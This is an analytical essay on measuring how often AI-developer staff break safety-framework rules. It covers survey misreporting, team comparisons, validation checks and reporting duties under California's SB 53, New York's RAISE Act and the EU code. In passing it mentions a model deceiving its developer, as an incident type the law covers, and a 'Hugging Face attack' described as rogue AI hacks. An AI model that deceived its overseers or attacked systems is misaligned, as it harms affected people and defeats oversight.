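If 10% of staff commit a breach, that rate can't fall by 11 points. If the company halved the rate to 5%, the two surveys would show a statistically significant fall only about 28% of the time. Even if the company eliminated the breach, the surveys would show no significant fall almost 20% of the time. If 40% of rule-breakers lied in both years, measured changes of 7 to 11 points would correspond to true changes of about 12 to 18 points.

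The assumption that misreporting stays constant is also doubtful. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both years, there are no false positives, and 30% of rule-breakers deny the breach in the first survey. The expected estimate is then 7%. If the company dismisses somebody for breaking the rule and 70% of rule-breakers deny it in the next survey, the expected estimate falls to 3%. The company may conclude that the dismissal deterred people, since a real fall in violations could produce the same result.

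Publicity can raise or lower the estimate. News that staff across the industry ignore a ban could make people more willing to admit that they do too, while a leaked survey result could make them afraid to admit it. A training course could increase admissions by teaching people which tools need approval. Repeating a placebo question each year would help to detect a change in false positives, but not a change in how often people lie.

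The rules may also change between surveys. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its safety framework that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Some edits only clarified the wording, but the May version revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This is another reason to ask about a specific act. The wording of the question should also stay the same in every survey. Markhof and colleagues found that firms responded very differently when the interviewer asked about complying with tax rules instead of not complying.

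### Which team is worst?

Comparisons between teams or companies can mislead because people in different places may lie at different rates. Suppose 12% of staff at one developer broke a rule, and 60% of those rule-breakers deny it because they distrust management. At another developer, 6% broke the rule and 10% of those deny it. If nobody falsely admits to breaking the rule, the surveys would find rates of 4.8% and 5.4%. The second developer would look slightly worse, despite having half as much rule-breaking, because fewer of its rule-breakers lied.

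Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group's estimate with that group's own error rates when the rates may differ. A developer would then have to run a validation study in every team, which is hardly practical. The samples would be too small to compare teams reliably anyway. With forced response and 100 respondents in each of two divisions, the estimates would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

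Companies also have different rules, so ranking them by rule-breaking would favour the company with the fewest rules. If one developer bans outside coding assistants and another allows them, using one is a breach only at the first. The evaluator could instead compare how many people did the same act at each company.

### Rules that hardly anyone follows

A high figure can be informative even when nobody knows how many people lied. Suppose 40% of engineers admit, when asked directly, to using a coding assistant that the company hasn't approved. Missed rule-breakers could only make the true share higher. To find the lowest share consistent with the answers, the evaluator assumes that nobody lied and sets an upper limit on the false positive rate:

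minimum prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate)

If at most 10% of engineers who hadn't used the tool wrongly said yes, then at least 33% of those who answered had used it, give or take sampling error. This is a minimum, like the number of reviewers caught by hidden phrases at ICML. If 80% of engineers replied, at least about 27% of all engineers used the tool, even if none of those who didn't reply had used it.

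Checking compliance with safety policies is probably the best use of a survey at an AI developer. A ban isn't working whether the true figure is 35% or 60%, so a rough estimate is enough to reveal the problem. The company also needs to know why the ban isn't working, and the quiz about the rules would help with that.

Unclear rules could explain some violations. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it attributed some shortfalls to ambiguous wording and rewrote the policy. In February 2026 it gave staff an informal way to ask about potential violations.

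The same reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a low figure may only reflect fear.

### One breach can outweigh fifty

Prevalence measures how many people broke a rule, so someone who broke it once counts the same as someone who breaks it every day. Suppose 20 engineers each paste one harmless snippet of code into an unapproved chatbot, and another engineer pastes in confidential plans 200 times. Twenty-one people have broken the rule, but one of them is responsible for 91% of the breaches and probably nearly all of the harm.

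The company could ask how often staff did something prohibited, but the answers wouldn't show how serious the violations were. An engineer who runs a dangerous model once without its safeguards may do more damage than all the staff who use forbidden coding assistants. Harm also depends partly on luck, so someone who has caused no damage may have taken the same risk as someone who has caused a great deal.

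A survey is very unlikely to reveal a single serious breach. In a company of 1,000 people, one person is 0.1% of the staff, and a random sample of 300 would miss that person 70% of the time. If the sample included them and the survey used three coins, their yes would be indistinguishable from about 37 forced ones. If the survey asked the question directly, a single yes could easily be a careless click.

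A result of zero would not rule out such breaches either. Suppose all 300 people in the sample answer a direct question honestly and nobody says yes. If 8 of the company's 1,000 staff had committed the breach, there would still be about a 6% chance that the sample included none of them. For the most dangerous breaches, a developer needs controls that stop people from acting alone, and investigators who look into each case.

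### When the company departs from its own policy

Some failures to follow a safety framework involve no rule-breaking by staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53, California's frontier AI law. OpenAI had promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. The documents that accompanied its next major models, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers.

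OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. It found this alleged gap by reading published documents. Whoever is right, an engineer who worked on the release as instructed could truthfully say in a survey that they had broken no rule.

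Anthropic's review of 2024 also covered the company's own conduct. For instance, the company had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. They were the company's failures to meet its commitments, so it would make little sense to express them as a percentage of staff.

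The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack resulted from "OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. The allegation concerns the company's decision, not disobedience by its staff.

The evaluator could instead ask staff what they witnessed, with a question such as "Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, did you see the company release a model before it had finished a test that its framework requires?" Witnesses don't have to incriminate themselves, but they may still fear retaliation or worry about confidentiality. They may also not know that a senior committee approved an exception.

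As with questions about colleagues' breaches, 50 people could answer yes because of one well-known incident, while five departures from policy might produce no yes answers if only the chief executive's office knew about them.

One way to avoid counting the same incident several times is to ask each witness how many colleagues also knew about it, then count each report as one divided by the total number of witnesses. If all 50 witnesses report an incident, each report counts as one-fiftieth and the total is one incident. But people seldom know exactly who else knew. It is also hard to tell whether anonymous reports describe the same incident unless they include details that might identify the witnesses. It would be safer to treat several such reports as a reason to investigate than to use them to estimate the number of incidents.

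### Adding logs, audits and internal reports

A survey is more useful if the evaluator can compare its results with other evidence. The most informative comparison is with a validated subsample, a random group of respondents whose conduct investigators also check.

Suppose 400 employees answer a direct question under their own names, after clear notice of the check, and 48 say yes. Investigators examine 100 of them:

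| Answer | Checked | Had broken the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 8 |
| No | 88 | 5 |

The evaluator can apply these results to all 400 respondents. Two-thirds of the 48 who said yes is 32 people, and 5/88 of the 352 who said no is 20, so an estimated 52 of the 400, or 13%, broke the rules. The standard error is about 2.9 points. But the 100 people checked included 13 rule-breakers, which gives the same 13% estimate with a standard error of 3.4 points. If investigators can establish the truth for 100 people, surveying another 300 adds little precision.

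The check would be more valuable if the evaluator could apply its error rates to breaches that leave no trace, but that use is the hardest to justify. An engineer may admit to an odd session on a company server because the logs show it, but deny using a chatbot on their phone because no log does. The error rate for server use would then understate the error rate for phone use.

An anonymous survey can't link answers to logs, but it can include separate questions about breaches on company systems and elsewhere. If the survey and the logs give similar figures for company systems, that is mildly reassuring about those systems, but not about personal phones.

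Counts of internal reports also need careful interpretation, because they depend on the reporting channel. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report potential non-compliance anonymously and offers them a choice of recipients. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy did not provide for anonymous reports and that managers had to approve an investigation before it began. If one company received ten reports and another received none, the difference might therefore reflect their channels more than their staff's conduct. A rise in reports after a company improves its channel could be a good sign, if staff are reporting more of the non-compliance they see.

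When two sources record names, investigators can use the overlap to estimate the total number of rule-breakers, including those missing from both. If logs flag 30 people, colleagues report 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the usual estimate is 30 × 20/12 = 50 rule-breakers. Colleagues reported 12 of the 30 people in the logs, or 40%, so their 20 reports are probably about 40% of the total.

But suppose there are 100 rule-breakers, and half of them used only personal phones, alone at home. Neither the logs nor their colleagues could have detected those 50. The estimate of 50 would be right for people who broke the rules at the office, but it would be only half the true total. An audit of office computers would miss the same people. Of these sources, only a survey could reach them, and if they lied in it, all the sources would agree, which would look like strong evidence that their breaches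 never happened.

### What developers have to report

No current law that covers AI developers seems to require them to estimate how many of their staff break the rules. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments for new models and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. These documents cover the models and the company's safeguards, and they don't have to report breaches by staff.

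The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. Most types involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the rest involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers would hardly ever have to report that an employee had quietly skipped a review.

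CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier draft of the California bill that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported any substantial non-compliance with the developer's own safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A survey estimate would be weak evidence in such a case. It might suggest that about 20 people skipped a review, but it wouldn't identify them or show when they did it or whether the framework required that review. But it could give the Attorney General a reason to ask for the company's records.

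New York has a similar gap. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state's public records law doesn't cover those reports, so outsiders may never see them.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the only one of these documents that mentions staff surveys. One of its examples of a healthy "risk culture" is anonymous surveys showing that staff understand the company's framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. The quiz about the rules would fit this description well. The code doesn't suggest asking people about their own breaches. It does ask companies to explain how anyone got round their safeguards, but only after a serious incident.

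Company policies go somewhat further than the law. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of non-compliance with its framework, update its board on them every quarter, and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board and may tell the public. An outside reviewer could use a staff survey to decide which procedures to examine, though the policy doesn't mention such a survey.

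Auditors may soon have more opportunities to run such surveys. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could treat a high rate of admitted breaches as a reason to inspect a team, much as a tax authority uses warning signs to choose whom to audit. For that purpose, the estimate only has to show roughly which teams have more breaches.

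### The danger of a good result

A low estimate would be weak evidence that nearly all staff comply with safety policies. Suppose a forced-response survey of 400 employees gives an estimate of 1%, and the company announces that 99% of its staff follow its safety rules. The 95% interval runs from about −3% to 5%, and if the method also missed 60% of rule-breakers, the true rate could be nearly 14%. The estimate also wouldn't measure how serious the violations were or cover decisions made by the company itself.

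SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised 99% compliance while knowing how weak the evidence was could arguably break that rule. A false sense of safety inside the company may be the greater danger, since a board that sees a 1% violation rate might cut the budget for audits that would have found violations the survey missed.

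The figure would become even less reliable if the company made it a target. Managers whose bonuses depended on it could tell their teams how much a good result mattered, and staff would understand which answers to give. They could also approve every exception in advance, which would turn breaches into permitted acts without making them safer.

The company could instead drop the rule. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that if the law protected only whistleblowers who reported breaches of company policy, companies would have a reason not to adopt strong policies. A regulator that ranked developers by how often staff broke their own rules would create the same incentive.

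If the results are secret, however, a company could ignore a bad one. It would be better to publish every result, together with the placebo estimate and the range of true rates that are possible under error rates the evaluator chose in advance. In this example, the company would have to report that between 0% and 14% of its staff had broken the rule.
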